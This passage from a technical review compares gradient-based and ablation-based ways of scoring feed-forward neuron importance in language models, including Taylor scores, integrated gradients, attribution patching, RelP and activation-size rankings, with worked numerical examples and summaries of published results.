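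Zhao and colleagues also compared the measured slopes with ordinary gradients from backpropagation. The sizes matched, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the signs did not. With signs included, the correlation was around −0.9 in the two BERT models and between −0.13 and 0.30 in the five larger ones. Multiplying each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation raised this correlation to above 0.99 in BERT and to 0.81 in Llama-2-7b.

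This result is strange because a gradient is the slope for small shifts, including its sign. A positive shift in these experiments may have moved each activation away from zero instead of upwards. The measured slope would then equal the gradient times the sign of the activation, which is the correction that worked. This would also explain the BERT figures, since GELU gives a small negative output for any negative input, so most activations in such a model can be negative. Either way, the mismatch doesn't count against the Taylor score, because activation times gradient already includes the sign of the activation, and the absolute value then removes the sign of the product.

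The bigger limitation is that Zhao and colleagues chose neurons at random. A random neuron in a large model hardly affects the output, so a linear approximation is likely to fit well. The neurons at the top of a Taylor ranking have larger activations or gradients, and the experiment doesn't show that their effects are equally linear. Linearity weakened as shifts grew, but predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of at least 0.7 when the researchers shifted 4,096 random neurons together by up to 0.5 each.

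### First-order predictions for sparse-autoencoder latents

The closest match to the Taylor calculation is in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which studies latents, the features of a sparse autoencoder. Like a neuron, a latent has an activation at each token and adds a fixed vector scaled by that activation. Guo and colleagues zeroed one latent at a time, at every token except the first, and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. They compared this change with the gradient prediction for the same prompt, which is the signed Taylor estimate summed over tokens.

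| Model | Cases with the correct sign | Correlation between predicted and actual change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.97 |

The scores reliably predicted the direction of the ablation effect in all four models, but they predicted its size much less well in the two Gemma models. The correlations are ordinary rather than rank correlations, so a few badly predicted large effects could lower them a lot.

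Guo and colleagues also tested how far the linear approximation holds by adding increasing multiples of a latent's vector at the last token. Predictions were almost exact for changes of a quarter of a standard deviation. At a change equal to the latent's maximum activation, the error exceeded half of the predicted effect for 4% to 24% of latents, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this share was 65% to 74%.

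Identifying the single most influential latent was harder. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the gradient identified it in all 28 when latents were changed by one standard deviation, in 16 when they were changed by their maximum activation, and in five when they were changed by five times that maximum. Random choice would be right in about three. Zeroing changes a latent by at most its maximum activation, so 16 out of 28 probably underestimates the gradient's accuracy under ablation.

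These results favour the first-order approach, but it may work better on latents than on neurons. Autoencoders keep latents inactive most of the time, so zero is a normal value for a latent but not for a gated neuron. Guo and colleagues also tested only one layer in each model.

### Does ablation deserve to be the standard?

All of these comparisons use the measured effect of an intervention as the correct answer, but researchers disagree about which intervention to use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary activation value for the model and may not be neutral. The risk of pushing activations outside the model's normal range, which Arora and colleagues mentioned, can also be severe. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept only a small circuit, removing 71–95% of the connections between components. With zero ablation, accuracy fell below 0.4% in every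 model with at least 410 million parameters, while models of various sizes kept between 14% and 68% with mean ablation.

The choice of ablation method also changed one of that paper's conclusions. Circuits worked slightly better on the kind of input the researchers had extracted them from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when the researchers replaced activations with values from other inputs, but not in any model when they used mean ablation.

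Mean ablation isn't neutral either, because its result depends on the dataset used to compute the average, and the average can itself be an unusual value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting feature maps to their means damaged image networks significantly more than setting them to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that nearly any replacement creates a combination of activations that the model would almost never produce by itself. It proposes replacing a component's activation with the constant that gives the lowest loss.

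How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the top 1% of units for various grammatical phenomena and compared the drops in accuracy under each method. The drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2. In the first five, average activations were very close to zero, so both methods set units to nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. These correlations are for whole sets of units, so the ranking of individual neurons could still differ between the two methods.

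The choice of baseline can have just as little effect on the scores. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) scored neurons with RelP, once against zero and once against a contrasting input. Both baselines gave the same top 50 neurons in the same order, and the two lists of 1,024 neurons had 944 in common.

A fair test should compare a score with the ablation it approximates, which for the Taylor score is zero ablation. An equivalent score for mean ablation would multiply the gradient by the activation minus its average. Comparing the ordinary Taylor score with mean ablation mixes approximation error with the difference between the two ablations.

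Ablation rankings also depend on what one measures afterwards. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ablated attention heads in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. Mishra ranked the heads by how much ablating them damaged the final answer's tokens, and again by how much it damaged the reasoning tokens. The two rankings had rank correlations of only 0.12 to 0.35. The reasoning usually states the answer, so the model can copy it and the loss on the answer tokens is close to zero. In two models with 1.5 billion parameters, pruning by the answer-based ranking left accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower than pruning by the reasoning-based ranking.

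### Effects too small to measure

A more basic problem is that the effect of ablating a single neuron can be too small to measure reliably. Mishra ablated feed-forward neurons in a reasoning model that has 250,880 of them. The median effect on the loss was 0.000024, while rounding-sized disturbances alone changed the loss by about 0.0001. When Mishra measured the importance of single neurons separately on two halves of the data, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.06. It was 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

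Noise in the ablation measurements limits how well any score can appear to perform. By a standard rule of thumb, even a perfect score's correlation with a noisy measurement is at most the square root of the correlation between repeated measurements. Here the repeats correlate at 0.06, so the maximum is about 0.24. A low correlation between Taylor scores and single-neuron ablations could therefore come mostly from noise in the ablations.

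The evidence does not fully support Mishra's conclusion that attributing importance to single neurons is ill-posed with any estimator. Ablation subtracts two nearly identical losses, so rounding error can be larger than the difference. Backpropagation computes the gradient without that subtraction, and may give a usable estimate of an effect too small for ablation to detect. Running the model at higher numerical precision would also let ablation detect smaller effects, but it would not help if the neurons' effects really differ between the two halves of the data.

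Mishra also reports that single-neuron effects cancel out. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, the single-neuron effects always summed to a negative number, but ablating the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of the groups. Interactions between neurons could cause this mismatch, but so could a small constant error in the baseline loss, because each sum would include that error a hundred times.

### The comparison that is missing

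Apparently no one has done a large neuron-by-neuron comparison of Taylor scores with ablation on a current language model. Molchanov and colleagues' experiment has the right design, but it used image networks from a decade ago. Guo and colleagues apply the Taylor formula to a different kind of unit. Zhao and colleagues study feed-forward neurons, but they measure slopes for randomly chosen ones. The correlation between Taylor scores and ablation effects for feed-forward neurons in a gated model could plausibly be anywhere from poor to very good.

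Compute time doesn't explain the gap, because the test doesn't require ablating every neuron. Ablating 2,000 neurons one at a time, half from the top of the ranking and half at random, on 100 prompts would take 200,000 forward passes. At 0.05 seconds each, that is less than three hours. The top-ranked neurons are also the most likely to have effects large enough to measure.

In other settings, researchers typically use gradients to narrow down a large set of candidates and then test the best ones by intervention, according to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). This catches neurons that the score overrates but not those it misses. *AtP* (2024) describes a check for missed components, which is to set aside those with high estimated effects and patch random subsets of the rest. If the output changes very little, the ranking probably hasn't missed anything large. The equivalent for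 the Taylor score would be to zero random groups of low-scoring neurons, which takes a few hundred evaluations instead of 352,256.

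## Other gradient-based scores

Three choices go into the Taylor score: a baseline value of zero, a gradient at the actual activation, and an ordinary backward pass. The main alternatives each change one of them. They all estimate how the loss changes when a neuron's activation moves from its actual value $a$ to a baseline value $a'$, and they share one form:

$$\mathcal{L}(a') - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx (a' - a)\,G$$

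Here $G$ is some version of the gradient. The formula gives the signed Taylor estimate when $a' = 0$ and $G$ is the ordinary gradient. Some papers reverse the sign, or replace the loss with a margin or a probability.

| Score | Baseline value | Gradient | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | Zero | At the actual activation | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Usually zero or the value on a contrasting input | Average over the path from the baseline value | 8 to 16 in the studies below |
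| Attribution patching | Value on a contrasting input | At the actual activation | 1 |
| RelP | Zero or the value on a contrasting input | At the actual activation, with nonlinear operations made linear | 1 |

### Integrated gradients

Dai and colleagues found their knowledge neurons in BERT with integrated gradients, a method that other researchers had devised for scoring a model's inputs. It averages the gradient over $n$ steps as the activation rises from the baseline value, in their case zero, to its actual value:

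$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\right|_{\,a' + \frac{k}{n}(a - a')}$$

Each step needs its own forward and backward pass. With $n = 1$ and a zero baseline, the only step is at the actual activation, so the formula gives the Taylor score. With many steps, the average slope times the distance approaches the true change in loss, even if the loss curves along the path. The method therefore addresses saturation, where the slope at the actual activation is misleadingly small.

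In the two-neuron example, where each neuron adds 3 to a margin of 6, what this recovers depends on whether the neurons are moved along the path separately or together.

| Score | One neuron | Both neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | 0.0074 | 0.0148 |
| Integrated gradients, each neuron moving alone | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Integrated gradients, both moving together | 0.345 | 0.691 |
| True rise in loss on removal | 0.046 | 0.691 |

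Integrated gradients give the exact effect of removing a neuron when only that neuron's activation changes along the path. They also correct the ranking error in the confident example with one helpful and one harmful neuron, giving scores of 0.046 and 0.0024. But this version has no practical use, because one forward pass with the activation set to zero gives the same number, while ten steps of integrated gradients take about thirty times as much computation.

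The method saves computation only when many neurons share each pass, which requires changing their activations together. The scores then add up to the effect of removing the whole group, including interactions between neurons. In the example, each neuron gets half of 0.691, more than seven times the effect of removing it alone. A joint score therefore measures a neuron's share of the group's combined effect rather than the effect of ablating that neuron alone. If the group is a whole layer and the baseline is zero, the early steps also run the model with that layer almost switched off, far from its normal state.

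Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, compare attribution to dividing a payoff among the members of a coalition. They study input features, but the algebra is the same for neurons. A feature's first-order term and its own curvature term clearly belong to that feature. Interaction terms are harder to assign, and they argue that each should go only to the features involved. Integrated gradients along a straight path from zero shared by all features meet this condition to second order, giving each feature in a pair half of their interaction.

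The number of steps also affects the score. With ten steps and both neurons moving together, the formula above gives each neuron 0.274 instead of 0.345, because the steps start at a tenth of the activation and miss part of the steep stretch near zero. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives 0.343 with the same ten passes.

Papers that use the name also follow different paths. The original method moves the model's *input* from a baseline to its actual value. Arora and colleagues describe three adaptations to internal activations:

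- Conductance moves the input and, at every step, multiplies the neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step.
- IG-inputs also moves the input, but averages the gradients first and multiplies the average by the total change in activation.
- IG-activations leaves the input alone and moves the activation directly, as in the formula above.

Conductance and IG-inputs can differ a lot. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 2 during the first of two steps and then stays there, and its gradient is −0.5 after the first step and −0.1 after the second. Conductance gives $-0.5 \times 2 = -1.0$, while IG-inputs gives $-0.3 \times 2 = -0.6$. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled of the three, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. Their own experiments on neurons use IG-activations.

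### Attribution patching

Attribution patching keeps the ordinary gradient and changes the baseline value:

$$\mathcal{L}(a_{\text{contrast}}) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx (a_{\text{contrast}} - a)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

Here $a_{\text{contrast}}$ is the neuron's activation on an input that differs from the original in one chosen respect. The method requires one backward pass and one extra forward pass to collect the contrasting activations. It accounts for neurons that contribute about the same amount regardless of the input.

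Suppose we compare the sentence openings "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". Neuron P has an activation of 3.0 on both and a gradient of −0.05, so its Taylor score is 0.15 and its attribution-patching score is zero. Neuron Q has an activation of 0.8 on "keys" and 0.1 on "key", with a gradient of −0.1. Its Taylor score is 0.08, and its attribution-patching score is 0.07, the predicted increase in loss from swapping in the "key" activation. The Taylor score ranks P first because the model would do worse without it, while attribution patching ranks Q first because only Q carries information about whether the subject is plural.

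A contrastive score requires a contrasting input. For grammatical number, the researcher can create one by changing one word, and every other token keeps its position. For summarisation or translation, the right contrasting input is much less clear, and each choice would select different neurons. A zero baseline needs only ordinary examples of the task, which is an advantage for comparing a dozen dissimilar datasets.

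Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, applied attribution patching to neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the model picked the larger of two numbers. They ran pairs of prompts in which replacing one number changed which was larger, such as 60 and 10 in the first prompt and 3 and 10 in the second. They copied the internal representation of the two numbers from the first prompt into the run on the second, which made the model answer as if 3 were larger. For each of the 37,888 neurons in two layers, they then estimated the effect of restoring its activation from before the copying.

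One ranking covered changes to the first number, and another covered changes to the second. Twelve neurons were in the top 20 of both, six in each layer. The rankings served only to choose these candidates, and an intervention showed that they mattered. On 400 new examples, holding the twelve at their earlier values significantly weakened the effect of the copied representation on the answer. In the earlier layer, some of the twelve compared the numbers only within a limited range, and neurons in the later layer combined these partial comparisons.

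Attribution patching still uses a single slope, so curvature affects it as much as it affects the Taylor score. A contrasting activation is often but not always closer to the actual activation than zero is, which shortens the extrapolation.

### RelP

RelP leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass:

$$\mathcal{L}(a') - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{linear}}}{\partial a}$$

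The gradient comes from a replacement model that produces exactly the same output as the original on the given input, but treats parts of the calculation as constants. In Llama-style models, Arora and colleagues hold three quantities fixed:

- **The normalisation scale.** The backward pass treats the number that divides the residual vector as a constant.
- **The SiLU gate.** Swish, or SiLU, multiplies its input $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The backward pass keeps that factor at its current value.
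- **The attention weights.** The backward pass keeps the share of attention that each position pays to the others, so gradients flow only through the information that attention copies.

Fixing the SiLU gate also removes the sign disagreement in the earlier example, where scoring a gate output of −2 before and after SiLU gave opposite signs. RelP treats $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$ as a constant, so both scores are $-2 \times 0.12 = -0.24$.

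The multiplication in a gated layer needs a separate rule. With the gate factor fixed at $s$, a neuron's activation is a product of two linear functions of the layer's input $x$:

$$h = s\,(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

Multiplying each coordinate of $x$ by its gradient and summing gives $2h$, because each factor contributes a full $h$. Without a correction, a path through five gated layers would get 32 times the correct credit. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each such product. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores of a layer's inputs then add up to its output, so the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. Integrated gradients also have this property but need many passes.

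Attribution scores can sum to the output and still mispredict the effect of ablating a single neuron. In the earlier example with two factors of 2, removing a neuron that contributed 1 to each factor lowered the product by 3, while the gradient predicted 4. If a second neuron supplies the other half of each factor, the ordinary gradient's predictions total 8, twice the output of 4. The half rule gives each neuron 2, which sums to the correct total but underestimates the drop of 3 from removing either neuron alone.

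Holding the normalisation scale constant also solves only part of the problem. In the earlier example, where normalisation turned $(100, 1)$ into about $(1, 0.01)$, RelP holds the scale at 100 and correctly predicts that zeroing the large coordinate lowers its normalised value by 1. But it also predicts that the other coordinate will stay at 0.01, and that coordinate actually rises to 1. Similarly, RelP's score for an early neuron leaves out the neuron's effect on later attention patterns, even if that is how the neuron helps with the task.

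RelP also does not deal with saturation of the loss itself. In the two-neuron example, everything before the margin is already linear, so RelP gives the same 0.0074 as the Taylor score. With the margin scored instead of the loss, both methods give exactly 3 for each neuron. The studies below that use RelP score a margin or something close to it, which would help the Taylor score as well.

### The test on subject-verb agreement

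Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to continue the start of a sentence with a verb that agreed with the subject. The four templates ranged from simple subjects, such as "The parents", to ones with another noun between subject and verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each template, the researchers scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the selected neurons on 40 other pairs. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

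They evaluated each selected set $C$ with two mean-ablation tests. Let $M$ be the intact model's average margin, $M_{\text{only }C}$ the margin after ablating every neuron outside $C$, $M_{\text{without }C}$ the margin after ablating $C$, and $M_0$ the margin after ablating all neurons.

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{only }C} - M_0}{M - M_0} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{M_{\text{without }C} - M_0}{M - M_0}$$

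Faithfulness should be close to 1, because the set should be enough to produce the behaviour. Completeness, despite its name, should be close to 0, because removing a set that contains all the relevant neurons eliminates the behaviour. For example, if the intact margin is 4, ablating everything brings it to 0, the set alone gives 3.6, and the rest of the model gives 1.2, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.3. Such a set would be nearly sufficient, but other neurons could produce part of the behaviour without it, so the two measures together are sensitive to redundancy.

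With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect values on both measures. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result, even though they used ten backward passes and RelP used one. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two, but 200 is still tiny compared with the model's 458,752 neurons per position.

This test had the usual advantage of a contrast, so Arora and colleagues repeated it with a zero baseline, scoring neurons on the original sentences alone. Feed-forward neurons still formed much smaller sets than the other neuron-level units they tried, such as coordinates of a layer's output, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The same held when they evaluated the sets with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. The zero-baseline test is the closest to the Taylor method's usual setting, although its margin still compared the correct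 verb with the wrong one and so kept some information about the contrast.

The comparison leaves out the plain Taylor score, which uses the ordinary gradient at the actual activation. RelP beats integrated gradients on these neurons, but we can't tell from this comparison how much either method improves on the Taylor score. The closest evidence is from a public benchmark on which Arora and colleagues scored the connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1. The figures are the average distance of faithfulness from 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better.

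| Method | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting input | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | 0.10 |
| Attribution patching, mean activation as baseline | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, moving activations | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.74 |

On average, RelP only ties with attribution patching, another single-pass method, on this benchmark, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method. Their RelP result is also the best of several variants. The extra passes of integrated gradients made the results slightly worse. Replacing the contrasting input with an average baseline had a larger effect, nearly doubling the error. However, the benchmark removes components by swapping in contrasting activations, which favours scores that use the same contrast. The components are also far larger than neurons, so the tie may not hold for neurons.

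Arora and colleagues also used RelP with a zero baseline to study questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They scored neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept those that accounted for at least 0.5% of it. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups using automatically written descriptions. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's most likely next word for every group except "state". Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The researchers chose the groups and multipliers after looking at the results, so this is better evidence that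 high-scoring neurons can matter than that most of them do.

### How much do the lists change?

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) shows more directly how these choices affect the ranking. It also examines agreement, using Pythia-1b, which has 131,072 feed-forward neurons and no gated layers. The researchers ranked neurons with RelP on 400 sentence pairs, using a zero baseline, then changed one part of the method at a time.

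| Change to the method | Shared neurons in the top 50 | Shared neurons in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting input as baseline instead of zero | 50 | 944 |
| Integrated gradients with eight steps instead of RelP | 44 | Not given |
| Gradient through later feed-forward layers allowed | 42 | 356 |

The choice of baseline made little difference, although the example of neurons P and Q suggests that it would. Two features of the experiment probably explain this. First, the score measured the gap between a singular and a plural verb, so a neuron that raised both equally already had a gradient of zero. Second, many of the important neurons at the subject were plural detectors, which were strongly active on plural nouns but behaved much the same on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns. The contrasting value may therefore often have been close to zero. Other tasks may not share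 these features, and zero is a less typical value in gated layers.

The close agreement with integrated gradients suggests that RelP's linear replacements did not distort the top of this ranking much. However, the two methods are closely related, and lists from less similar methods often overlap far less. RelP took about 40 seconds per token position on one graphics card, and integrated gradients took about two minutes.

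The last row of the table concerns double credit. In the chain where neuron 1 only drives neuron 2, both receive a score of 0.1 for the same effect. The researchers avoided this with stop-gradients, which block the backward pass at chosen points. When they scored a neuron, they blocked the gradient through all the other feed-forward layers, leaving only the paths through the residual stream and attention. With this change, the score for neuron 2 stays at 0.1 and the score for neuron 1 falls to zero.

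The scores in the chain now add up correctly, but neuron 1's score is a wrong estimate of the effect of ablation, since removing the neuron would still raise the loss by 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that both options bias the scores. Blocking the gradient undervalues neurons that work through later feed-forward layers, and leaving it open can credit every neuron in a chain for the same effect. Arora and colleagues had used stop-gradients only to measure direct connections between pairs of neurons, and left the gradient open when ranking neurons.

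The two versions shared only about a third of their top 1,024 neurons, yet the lists worked almost equally well. The researchers measured each list's necessity, the share of the agreement gap that disappears after mean ablation, and its sufficiency, the share of the shift to the other verb form that comes from swapping in activations from the other sentence. Together with the relevant attention heads, the direct list scored 98% for necessity and 99% for sufficiency, and the list with the gradient left open scored 95% on both. Two lists can differ in many of their lower-ranked neurons and still have very similar effects, because many of those neurons contribute little or can replace one another.

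The researchers' final circuit contained one attention head and 18 neurons. All 18 neurons ranked in the top 35 with or without stop-gradients, and also under integrated gradients. The circuit had a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. RelP alone did not produce it, because the researchers added a few candidates by hand from a different method before pruning, but all 18 neurons would have been on a RelP list of 35.

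### Signed scores and NeuronLLM

NeuronLLM, the method that Li and colleagues published in January 2026, combines integrated gradients with signed scores. For each neuron it computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{a}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \left.\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\right|_{\frac{k}{16}a}$$

where $P$ is the probability of the right option among the four in a multiple-choice question. A positive score means that the neuron's activation raises this probability. After adding up scores over questions and dropping neurons with conflicting roles, the method keeps the 100 most helpful neurons and the 100 most harmful ones.

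To damage performance, the researchers set helpful neurons to zero and doubled the activations of harmful ones. To improve it, they did the reverse. They changed 100 neurons at a time in three models and tested four tasks: recognising names, identifying phrases, classifying sentiment and answering common-sense questions. On LLaMA 2-7B, the damaging changes lowered accuracy by an average of 51% of its original value, and the improving changes raised it by 17%. The path in the formula runs only from zero to the actual activation, so the score is a less direct guide to the effect of doubling an activation than to the effect of removing it.

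Li and colleagues label their main baseline "TN", which their reference list shows is short for *Truth Neurons* (2025), not "task neurons". That paper is by a different group and is about truthfulness. The other two main baselines were also designed for other purposes. One finds neurons relevant to a particular query, and the other is Dai and colleagues' method for facts. Li and colleagues adapted TN and the query method to whole tasks by adding their own way of combining scores over examples. They did not test CGVST (the special-token method for task-specific neurons). They also did not test the plain Taylor score, so the results don't show whether 16 steps are better than one.

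The main comparison also gives NeuronLLM two lists and the baselines only one, but separate tests in the paper allow a fairer comparison. The table shows the average fall in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Model | NeuronLLM, helpful neurons only | TN, helpful neurons only | NeuronLLM, both lists | TN, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | 42.1 | 34.6 | 51.4 | 39.7 |
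| Baichuan 2-7B | 46.0 | 16.3 | 54.2 | 33.4 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 22.8 | 4.6 | 33.0 | 15.2 |

NeuronLLM still performs better when both methods use the same lists, so its advantage doesn't come only from the harmful neurons. But adding those neurons improved both methods on every model, which supports keeping the sign of the attribution score. Some of that gain may come from selection, because Li and colleagues tried eleven ratios of helpful to harmful neurons and reported the best result in each setting.

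Changing a few neurons is enough to lower accuracy. On common-sense questions in LLaMA 2-7B, changing ten neurons lowered it by 17% of its original value, changing 100 by 50%, and changing 500 by 53%. The decline probably levelled off because accuracy was already close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Average accuracy on the four tasks was 54% before the intervention and about 26% afterwards.

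A fall to chance level could mean that the model lost the ability to judge sentiment, or the ability to match an answer to its letter, which all four tasks require in this format. When Li and colleagues instead changed 100 neurons that appeared on the lists of more than one task, accuracy in Baichuan 2-7B fell by 53%, almost as much as the 54% from the separate task lists. In LLaMA 2-7B, it fell by 38%, compared with 51% from the separate lists. Restricting $P$ to the four options doesn't separate these two abilities, because a neuron that helps the model pick the right letter in *any* multiple-choice test still gets a high score.

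## Scores that need no gradient

The Taylor score measures how strongly a neuron's contribution to the residual stream, $a\,w_j$, points along $g$, the gradient at the layer's output. Several methods replace $g$ with something available from a forward pass. In the table, $u$ is the vector whose dot product with the final residual stream gives the answer token's logit.

| Score | Calculation for one neuron | What it measures |
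|---|---|---|
| Taylor score | $\lvert a\,(g\cdot w_j)\rvert$ | Estimated change in loss on removal |
| Activation size | Average of $\lvert a\rvert$ | How strongly the neuron responds |
| Predictivity | Accuracy of guessing the label from $a$ | What the activation reveals about the label |
| Direct contribution | $a\,(u\cdot w_j)$, or a version with probabilities | Push on the answer token, ignoring later layers |
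| HONES | Fall in $a\,(u\cdot w_j)$ when important attention heads are disrupted | The part of that push that depends on those heads |

### Activation size and frequency

The simplest score averages the absolute activation over a task's tokens. A variant counts how often the activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero. Neither needs a label or a loss, so neither measures whether the model uses the neuron's output for the task. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 6 and a gradient of 0.001, while neuron B has an activation of 0.3 and a gradient of −0.4. A is 20 times as active as B, but its Taylor score is 0.006, compared with 0.12 for B.

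Activation size also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a SwiGLU layer, doubling a neuron's weights in $W_{\text{up}}$ and halving its weights in $W_{\text{down}}$ leaves the model's output exactly the same. The activation doubles and the gradient halves, so the Taylor score doesn't change. Multiplying the activation by the length of $w_j$ fixes the scale but still ignores direction. That product does set an upper limit on the Taylor score:

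$$\lvert a\,(g\cdot w_j)\rvert \le \lvert a\rvert\,\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert$$

A neuron's Taylor score can't exceed the product of its activation size, the norm of its output weights and the norm of the loss gradient at the layer's output. A neuron with a tiny activation and ordinary output weights can't have a high score, but a very active neuron can have any score up to its limit. Most score far below it, because reaching it requires the output weights to align with the gradient, and two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 1/64. Activation size should therefore be better at identifying neurons that can be removed with little effect than neurons that perform a task.

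Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, zeroed the ten most active feed-forward neurons in Llama-7B for each of 3,141 factual questions. This raised the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 22.9%, although the average log-probability fell slightly.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, got a very different result with GPT-2 large. Zeroing the ten most active neurons left the correct last word of a sentence with an average probability of 0.7%, compared with 98.7% after zeroing the ten neurons with the longest output vectors. In Yu and Ananiadou's test of the same model, the probability rose from 7.1% to 8.6%. Kavuri and colleagues tested only ten sentences, all from hateful Wikipedia comments, which is too few to settle the matter. But zeroing the neurons that were most active on one sentence also made predictions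 much worse on another, which suggests that these neurons matter to text in general.

### Xie's comparison

Xie and colleagues made the most direct comparison between activation size and the Taylor score, using translation models. The table shows the gains in BLEU over the undivided model.

| Setting | Gain with Taylor score | Gain with activation size | Directions in which Taylor did better |
|---|---|---|---|
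| Many-to-many | 1.25 | 1.02 | 8 of 8 |
| One-to-many | 0.32 | 0.40 | 4 of 12 |

These are small models from 2021, with 65 and 90 million parameters. The choice of score has little influence in this design because it mostly affects the 10% of neurons that aren't general, and further training can make up for a poor allocation. Raising the shared portion from 90% to 95% lowered the many-to-many average by 0.47, twice the gap between the two scores. Xie and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, so the 0.08 lead for activation size could easily be noise. The same score won in all eight many-to-many directions, which is harder to dismiss, but these results come from the same pair of models and aren't independent tests.

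The gradient may still help find the neurons that an unchanged model needs, even if it adds little for dividing up neurons before more training. In Molchanov and colleagues' image networks, the Taylor score matched ablation results better than activation size did.

### Neurons that are active on every task

A neuron that is highly active on mathematics problems may be highly active on everything. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for such neurons with four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual questions. They kept the neurons that ranked among the most active in their part of the model on all four prompts, then zeroed progressively more of them, starting with the highest-ranked.

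In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 of these "keystone neurons", 0.0072% of the total, reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero. Zeroing 90 random neurons lowered it by about two percentage points at most. Guessing on MMLU, one of the benchmarks, would score about 25% because each question has four options, so a score of zero means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. Holding the neurons at their average activations did just as much damage, so the collapse isn't explained by the choice of zero as the replacement value. Selecting neurons with five separate groups of prompts produced nearly the same set each time, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.97.

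Ji and colleagues count rows and columns of attention matrices as neurons and measure activation before the nonlinearity, so many of the 90 may not be feed-forward neurons in the sense used here. Activation rankings still have the same problem. A ranking based on mathematics alone would put these neurons near the top, and zeroing them would ruin the model's performance on mathematics and on everything else.

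Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, found this mixture while fitting language models onto a device with 8 GB of memory. They ranked feed-forward neurons by summed absolute activation and took the top 40% of each layer in Llama-3.2-3B. Each pair of lists for question answering, summarisation and translation shared 68–72% of their neurons, whereas unrelated lists of that size would share 40%. The paper also reports an overlap of 24–26% between tasks and describes the procedure in almost the same words, so it is unclear how distinct the lists are. It uses the same score for the neurons it calls "task-specific", which are scored on one task, and those it calls "model-specific", which are scored on several.

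The mixture does little harm when the goal is to save memory, since a device should load the neurons that every task needs. The ranking was also useful for choosing which neurons to leave out, as the upper limit on the Taylor score would suggest. Kabakibo and colleagues loaded 70% of the neurons in most layers and computed only some of those for each prompt. On a question-answering test, Llama-3.2-3B gave exactly the right answer 11.6% of the time when they chose the loaded neurons by activation and 0.3% when they chose at random. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 35.7% and 29.7%.

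Using the gradient solves only part of this problem. It lowers the rank of active neurons that are irrelevant to the loss, like neuron A, but not the rank of neurons that every task needs.

### Predicting the label

Another approach asks how well one could guess the right label from a single neuron. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, first computed each neuron's average activation $\bar a$ over the training examples of a two-label task. They then guessed label 1 whenever the activation exceeded $\bar a$, and measured accuracy on held-out examples:

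$$\text{predictivity} = \max(\text{accuracy},\; 1 - \text{accuracy})$$

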